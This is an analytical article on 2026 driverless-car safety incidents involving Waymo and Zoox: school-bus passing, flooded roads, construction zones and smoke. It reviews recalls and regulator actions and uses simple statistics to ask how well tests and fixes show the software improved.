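On the clear, dry morning of 12 January 2026, after Waymo had updated every car, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. The car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while children were boarding. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt. This preliminary account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate vehicles. The board hasn't determined the probable cause or explained the assistant's answer.

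The car stopped and asked for help when it was uncertain, as a monitor should make it do, and the error came afterwards. The question also combined two facts, so a "No" could mean either that the vehicle wasn't a school bus or that its signals were off.

A car could treat the answer as further evidence instead of an instruction. Suppose its software puts the probability of active signals at 90 per cent, and assistants answer such questions correctly 98 per cent of the time. After a "No", the probability is

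0.9 × 0.02 / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 16 per cent

A slightly longer wait matters little compared with a 16 per cent chance of driving past children. These figures are invented and assume that the assistant and the software make independent errors, which may not be true if both rely on the same unclear image.

Companies can test remote assistants as they test monitors, by mixing recorded scenes with known answers into their work. By the rule of three, about 300 correct answers in a row would show an error rate below 1 per cent for that kind of question. The tests should include time pressure and poor images, because an assistant who does well on clear images may do worse during a real trip. A Senate investigation has raised concerns about companies' use of remote assistants, according to School Bus Fleet.

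### Water that the car had detected

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo approached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40-mph limit. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, and the car slowed but kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The Washington Times (2026) reports that the flood, in San Antonio, swept the car away and that nobody was hurt.

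Slowing down is a reasonable response to many uncertain hazards, such as an object that could be a plastic bag or a rock, but it helps much less with flooding because a car can lose control in deep water even at low speed. Waymo describes the defect as affecting only faster roads, which suggests that a coverage table pairing flooding with speed limits could have exposed it. The tests for flooding on faster roads would have had to include the planner and require the car to stop, because a check of the object list alone would have recorded a correct detection and missed the defect.

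Waymo restricted driving the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads that might flood. This changed the ODD but did not repair the software's decision. NHTSA noted in its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), that Waymo had not yet supplied the final remedy, and required an amended report. The restrictions were apparently not enough. That month Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

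NHTSA is also examining whether a Waymo was driving cautiously enough before it hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, given the time of day and the children nearby. The car braked from 17 miles per hour before the collision, and NTSB says the child reported minor injuries. Education Week (2026) quotes a Waymo statement that called the reduction in impact speed a demonstration of the system's safety benefit. A test of reaction time alone wouldn't settle NHTSA's question, because a car can react faster than a person would and still have approached too fast.

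### Construction zones and smoke

Waymo's freeway recall filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026), lists 13 cars that entered construction zones. Six drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix on 11 and 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars responded to closures. On 18 May, the other seven drove between cones into lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area.

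The 13 entries happened on only three dates, so they are closer to three independent pieces of evidence than to 13. In the later group, the vehicles also drove through cones instead of past a ramp sign, so a test that repeated the Phoenix cases might not have revealed this failure.

Waymo says the defect arose because its cars failed to recognise the construction zone, gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Testers can separate these causes by rerunning each case with the true positions of the cones and closures, as they can for simulated crashes. For planned work at least, a monitor could also have compared each intended route with road authorities' lists of closures, which don't depend on the cars' cameras. Waymo later improved how it identifies planned construction zones, among other changes.

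The Zoox case is closer to a pure perception failure. On 20 June, an empty Zoox car drove into smoke that hid an active fire scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote worker guided it as it reversed, and firefighters then put out cones. Zoox says in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) that its software may not detect and respond to heavy smoke. It updated all 105 cars on public roads by 15 July. A week before the recall became public, the top American road-safety official had warned of a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency responders, according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026).

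Smoke is a known triggering condition, so including it in an ODD list would have shown whether the tests covered it. A monitor for unfamiliar inputs might also have raised an alarm, but only if smoke looked different enough from the training images. Zoox says its records contain no other event of this kind, but its fleet is so small that this is weak evidence about the rate. Software that fails to detect smoke may also fail to label other smoky trips, so people searching the records might not find them.

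### Did the fixes work?

Waymo decided on 30 October 2025 to release its school-bus fix and began installing it six days later, after what it calls successful validation. By 17 November every affected car had it. On 5 December Waymo said it believed recent fixes were sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

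Driving records could not have shown much by then about whether the fix worked. Waymo says its cars pass "thousands" of school buses a week. If the number was 2,000, the 12 citations came from about 14,000 encounters, or one in 1,200. At that rate, the roughly 5,000 encounters in the 18 days between the last installation and Waymo's statement would have led to about four citations. Zero citations would have suggested that the fix helped, but would have shown only that the new rate was below about one in 1,700. Showing a tenfold improvement would have taken about 18 weeks without a citation.

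Waymo cars continued to pass school buses. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports one case in Austin on 25 March 2026. On 6 November, NHTSA opened a query into whether the remedy was adequate, because most of the incidents reported in its investigation had happened after 17 November 2025. Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* had already concluded that the recall hadn't fully solved the problem.

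The incidents continued, so that conclusion is correct, but they don't show that the fix had no effect. The first known incident came only about eight weeks before the installation ended, and the period after the installation is much longer. If there had been 20 incidents in those eight weeks and 25 in the next 20 school weeks, most would have come after the fix even though the weekly rate had halved. The January case also had a different immediate cause, the assistant's answer, which a change to the priority-vehicle feature could not correct.

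Waymo replies that it has made significant improvements and has had no citations since March, in a statement quoted in Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Excluding the summer holidays, that is about 20 school weeks, or 40,000 encounters at the assumed 2,000 a week. Having no citations in that many encounters would put the rate below about one in 13,000, a large improvement if police and schools are still looking as hard as before. The current software may therefore be much better, even if the fix that Waymo called sufficient was inadequate.

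Waymo's freeway fix held up less well. The update was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority and slow the car when it might be in one. Freeway service began to resume on 25 June 2026. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November, and that another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 the next day. On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety".

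The June update may not have covered the Interstate 280 case. According to Waymo's filing, the update improved the response to emergency vehicles when a car detects that it may be in a construction zone. News reports don't mention construction there, so the improvement may not have activated. This is an inference, and neither Waymo nor the DMV has published a cause.

Waymo says the Route 101 incidents involved no injuries or collisions, and it has also paused freeway service in its other markets, as reported in Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. An analysis in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. That is consistent with the DMV's concern, because a car that drives through a closed lane raises the crash rate only if it hits something. The safety performance indicators in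 UL 4600 are meant for such cases. A company could detect the problem before anyone is hurt by counting how many times its cars enter closed lanes for every 1,000 closures they pass.

The DMV will lift the ban once Waymo shows that its corrections are effective, but it has not announced what rate it requires. Showing that the cars enter fewer than one in 10,000 closures would take about 30,000 independent passes without an entry.
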